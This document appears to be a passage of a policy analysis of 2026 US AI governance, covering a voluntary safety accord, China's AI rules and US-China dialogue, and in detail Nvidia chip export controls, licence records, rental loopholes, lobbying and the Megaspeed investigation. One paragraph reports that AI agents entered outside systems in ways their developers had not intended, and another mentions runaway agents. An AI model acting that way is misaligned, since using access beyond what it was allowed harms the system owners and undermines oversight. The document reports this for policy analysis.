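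A defender of the race can reply that a short lead might be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. On Gan's full-speed path, the labs need about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff period and only 3 months for the rest, so a rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. Past gaps between chatbots don't show how much a gap would matter under those conditions. But this reply assumes a very fast takeoff, which would also leave safety researchers the least time to find mistakes.

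Abiri's claim about innovation holds for only some rules. Writing an incident report takes staff time but need not delay a product. Requiring approval from a licensed assessor could delay one for months if there were too few assessors. Amuse on X sees this danger in the FRONTIER Act, though the bill requires Congress's audit office to examine the supply of assessors every year. At the White House, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". If he is right, binding safety rules should slow his industry less than Trump fears.

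### China's rules and the dialogue

China's experience suggests that binding rules don't make a country lose the AI race. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it isn't supposed to answer. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In January 2025, more than a year after the Interim Measures took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones.

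The Chinese rules show that a country can regulate products and stay competitive, but not that it could limit research without losing ground. The Interim Measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, and much of the testing concerns political content, not catastrophic risk. China also softened the measures to help its industry, so its officials evidently face the same competing goal as American ones. The draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version required companies only to take effective steps to make it more accurate.

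Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* quotes China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who called AI the "main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that the hacking abilities of American models threatened China's infrastructure. That fear could push China to race harder, but it also gives China a reason to want limits on such models.

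The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, for the first time since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down appeals for joint safety work despite the progress at the summit.

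An incident channel can prevent one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It doesn't reveal how fast either country is developing AI, which a limit on pace would require knowing. Gan points out that when everyone else complies with a common limit, a lab can still improve its chances by secretly speeding up, and the same would apply to a country. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose model he summarises, also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The dialogue is therefore a reason to doubt that China would refuse every limit, but it doesn't yet provide a way to check compliance. OpenAI's Sam Altman said international coordination was the task companies would need the government's help with.

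### The three questions

No independent body compared the accord with the binding proposals. The closest thing to such a comparison was the 2025 report by California's experts, which favoured outside assessment and incident reporting. The accord includes a promise of outside assessment but omits incident reporting.

Trump's reasons were mainly about two competing goals, the lead over China and economic growth. He also disputed the risk, but cited no study that had lowered estimates of it. His point about existing powers was a real argument about how to design the policy, but it doesn't explain why companies should be free to keep incidents from the officials who hold those powers.

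Agents had entered outside systems in ways their developers hadn't intended, and this new evidence did prompt the accord. The evidence supported stricter policy, and the government moved in that direction, but it went no further than a set of promises.

The accord therefore probably leaves a policy gap on audits and incident reports. Some companies may not keep their promises, which is a good reason to write those promises into law, and companies that intend to keep them would lose little. Audits don't change the pace of development, so the fear of losing to China is a weak objection to requiring them. The argument that the United States should have slowed its own labs is weaker, because a limit on them alone might have given China the lead, and neither government could yet verify a limit that bound both.

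## American chip exports to China

In December 2025, nine months before he rejected new restrictions on American AI companies, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell one of its most powerful chips to Chinese companies. Revenue is the main argument for allowing such sales. The main argument for restricting them is rivalry with China, which is usually an argument against safety measures.

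### What the controls protect and what they cost

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. American companies design the best of these chips, and China can't yet make enough comparable ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has therefore restricted sales of the American chips to China since 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the restrictions mainly aim to keep America's lead in computing power and AI, and to keep the technology from China's military, which draws on civilian companies' advances.

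These aims concern national security more than AI safety, but the two overlap. A country short of chips will find it harder to build the most dangerous models, and whoever has a comfortable lead can spend more time on testing.

The controls reduced Nvidia's sales to China. Before the US tightened them, Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market and earned 13% of its revenue there, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. At its old share, Nvidia would earn $47.5 billion of that. The real loss is probably smaller, because Huang has an incentive to estimate high, China favours its own chipmakers, and Nvidia can sell some of the same chips elsewhere.

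The controls may also reduce American influence. Chinese developers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch to another supplier, but they have to switch if they can't buy from Nvidia, and they may not come back.

### How the policy changed

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Limit China's advanced computing and its military uses |
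| October 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800 | Close a gap in the first rule |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15% of proceeds for the government | Keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to approved buyers, with 25% for the government | Strengthen the American technology industry |
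| November 2026 | Licences required for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Stop companies from avoiding the controls by renting |

Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing chips that they didn't cover. After the first rule, it cut the speed of the connection between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When BIS restricted those chips too, Nvidia designed the H20.

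The H20 decision lasted only a few months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers using American technology. The government's 15% share raised legal doubts, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and federal law bars BIS from charging for export licences.

The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which it reviews each application for such sales instead of presuming that it will refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company's exports to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers or reduce the supply available to them.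 Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The government charges its 25% as an import duty when the chips arrive for testing, which may avoid the ban on export taxes.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the records date from 11 May and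 mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped".

Shepardson and Freifeld report that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". By August, however, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping these chips, but gave no reason. Financial Express relays a report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to believe, because if the $2.4 billion had paid for them all, each chip would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price.

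The approved sales would have added a lot of computing power to what China can make itself. Tom's Hardware cites a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder tells investors that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, can produce about 750,000 of them in 2026. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript. If each chip does 80% of the work of an H200, which is roughly in line with published speeds, Huawei's output for the year would equal 600,000 H200s. The table counts every exported chip as an H200 and assumes a price of $30,000 each.

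| Exports to China | Chips | Compared with Huawei's yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by May 2026 | 3.4 million | 5.7 times |
| Approved by May 2026 | 880,000 | 1.5 times |
| Sold for $2.4 billion, August to October 2026 | 80,000 | 13% |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | 20,000 | 3% |

If a Huawei chip has only half the computing power of an H200, the approved chips would provide 2.3 times the computing power of Huawei's output. The calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the chips China already had, and those its companies smuggle or rent, so the proportional increase in China's total computing power would be smaller. Even the small deliveries matter for training. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of 10,000 H200s to the systems used to train the GPT-4 generation of models, although American labs now use clusters at least ten times that size.

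### Would selling help or hurt?

Opponents of the sales argue that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. In the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and got 16,000. At a House hearing in January 2026, expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all of them warned that more American chips could greatly help China's AI industry and military (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)).

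Sales may also weaken America's bargaining position. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States had refused to negotiate over its export controls, and that some former officials objected when it began easing them in exchange for revenue or trade concessions. Once China knows that one control is negotiable, it has reason to demand that the United States remove others. After the United States approved H20 sales, China reportedly pressed for access to advanced memory chips, which Huawei needs for its own AI chips.

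Supporters of the sales reply that a ban protects Huawei from its strongest competitor. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article that mostly favours limits, calls this the best argument against them. With the Chinese market to itself, Huawei can earn money, improve its chips and later sell them abroad. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei grows more slowly and the United States can still threaten to cut off supply.

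China adopted a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, before the American export controls, so the controls didn't create its goal of self-sufficiency, though they may have made it more urgent. After the United States allowed H200 sales, Chinese officials began approving each purchase separately and let only about 10,000 chips per company into the mainland. They also barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. China can therefore import enough chips to train its best models and keep most other customers for Huawei. The case for selling depends on Chinese companies being free to buy American chips, and these restrictions prevent that. Under them, American sales help Chinese AI where it is weakest and take little business from Huawei.

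Allowing chip exports and banning them could both have effects that are hard to reverse. The United States can't recall chips after they are delivered, and lifting a ban years later wouldn't undo Huawei's growth in the meantime. A small first round of licences would have limited the risk from exports while showing how China responded.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and those chips may be newer than the ones it could legally import. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have restricted such rentals, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025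 that it wouldn't enforce it.

On 15 November 2026, BIS released a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. That is enough to run a model for many users or to do research, but far too few to train a leading model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among connected data centres.

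The rule may not survive in court, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its control and had supported a bill to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

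The United States keeps more control when Chinese customers rent chips than when they buy them, because a data centre can cut off a renter but Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. A government that wants both Chinese customers and control over the technology might therefore license monitored rentals of older chips before licensing any exports.

### Nvidia's influence

Lau and colleagues report that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia also led a campaign in 2025, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies could. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

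Huang also had unusual access to the president. Trump took him to Beijing for the May 2026 summit. Huang resigned in November while Nvidia's board was investigating national security concerns. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed it to. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang testified he didn't believe Trump expected anything in return.

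Evidence that money influenced the decision is weaker. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a hearing in December that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for a White House ballroom (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even if these figures are right, they don't show that the money changed the policy. House Democrats have begun investigating whether Nvidia shares associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

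These facts meet part of Carpenter's test for capture, because Nvidia worked hard for the change and got it. But Trump had other reasons to agree, including the government's share of the revenue and his negotiations with China's president, Xi Jinping. It is also unclear whether the change harmed the public, because the dispute over sales is unsettled.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was building data centres in Southeast Asia, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. American officials suspected that some of it had gone to China. According to the Commerce and Justice departments, as summarised by MeriTalk, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

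The dispute is about how Commerce lost control of the case. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators in August 2025 to ask for a meeting, saying Kessler had authorised the contact. The investigators refused, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that these events don't establish that the email caused the transfer or that Nvidia received favourable treatment.

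The Times also reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. Nvidia replied that Commerce had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and the investigation is still open.

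The delay in restricting Megaspeed is easier to judge. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy* reports that other agencies had proposed putting the company on the Entity List, which would make suppliers get a licence before selling it controlled technology, but Commerce didn't act. Commerce listed Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Protecting a criminal investigation is a weak excuse for the delay, since Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the inspection. A lack of staff may have contributed. Legis1 reports that Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened in July and defended a request for another $215 million for BIS.

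### What Congress did

Congress began moving against the sales in January 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for what became the AI Overwatch Act, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). By July, there was a move to add the act and two other measures to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)). The November scandal then gave lawmakers the kind of opening Kingdon described, with their proposals already written.

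Eastland reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to include the three measures in the defence bill, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, though lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a licence requirement. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

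Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the act's ban on those sales would mainly stop him from changing his mind. The act would make a larger difference to the chips he is willing to sell, because it would let Congress block licences for them, as it can with arms sales, according to the Business Times.

The hearings in early December produced admissions but no official findings. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that he said the company had complied with export controls. In November 2025, he had said that Nvidia had found no diversion. After Teter's testimony, Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a maker of video game chips (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee also authorised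 a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

That week Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

### The three questions

No independent assessment seems to have compared the benefits and drawbacks of the sales. The Congressional Research Service describes both positions without endorsing either. The witnesses at the January hearing favoured caution, but they testified after Trump had decided.

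The administration's reasons for loosening the controls mostly concerned competing goals: revenue, trade with China and the strength of American technology companies. It also made an argument about risk, that the chips were generations behind the latest technology. That argument is unconvincing for the H200, which was one generation behind Blackwell and about six times as powerful as the H20, a chip the administration had restricted on security grounds eight months earlier.

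Officials cited no new security assessment when they reversed course. Trump promised conditions that would allow "continued strong National Security", but neither the Commerce Department nor the White House answered when Axios asked how the licences would meet that standard (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). Kessler said only that export controls should evolve with technology. A classified assessment may exist, but nobody has mentioned one in public. Later evidence on smuggling and rented computing power supported stricter controls, and the government tightened them.

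The United States therefore probably had a policy gap in 2026. A total ban was not clearly the best policy, but BIS could have licensed a few thousand chips and waited to see who used them and whether Huawei lost any customers. Instead, it approved almost 880,000, and deliveries stayed small more because of Chinese import limits than because of American policy. The 18 months in which Chinese companies could freely rent restricted chips are harder to defend, because the government had dropped a rule against such rentals without having a replacement ready.
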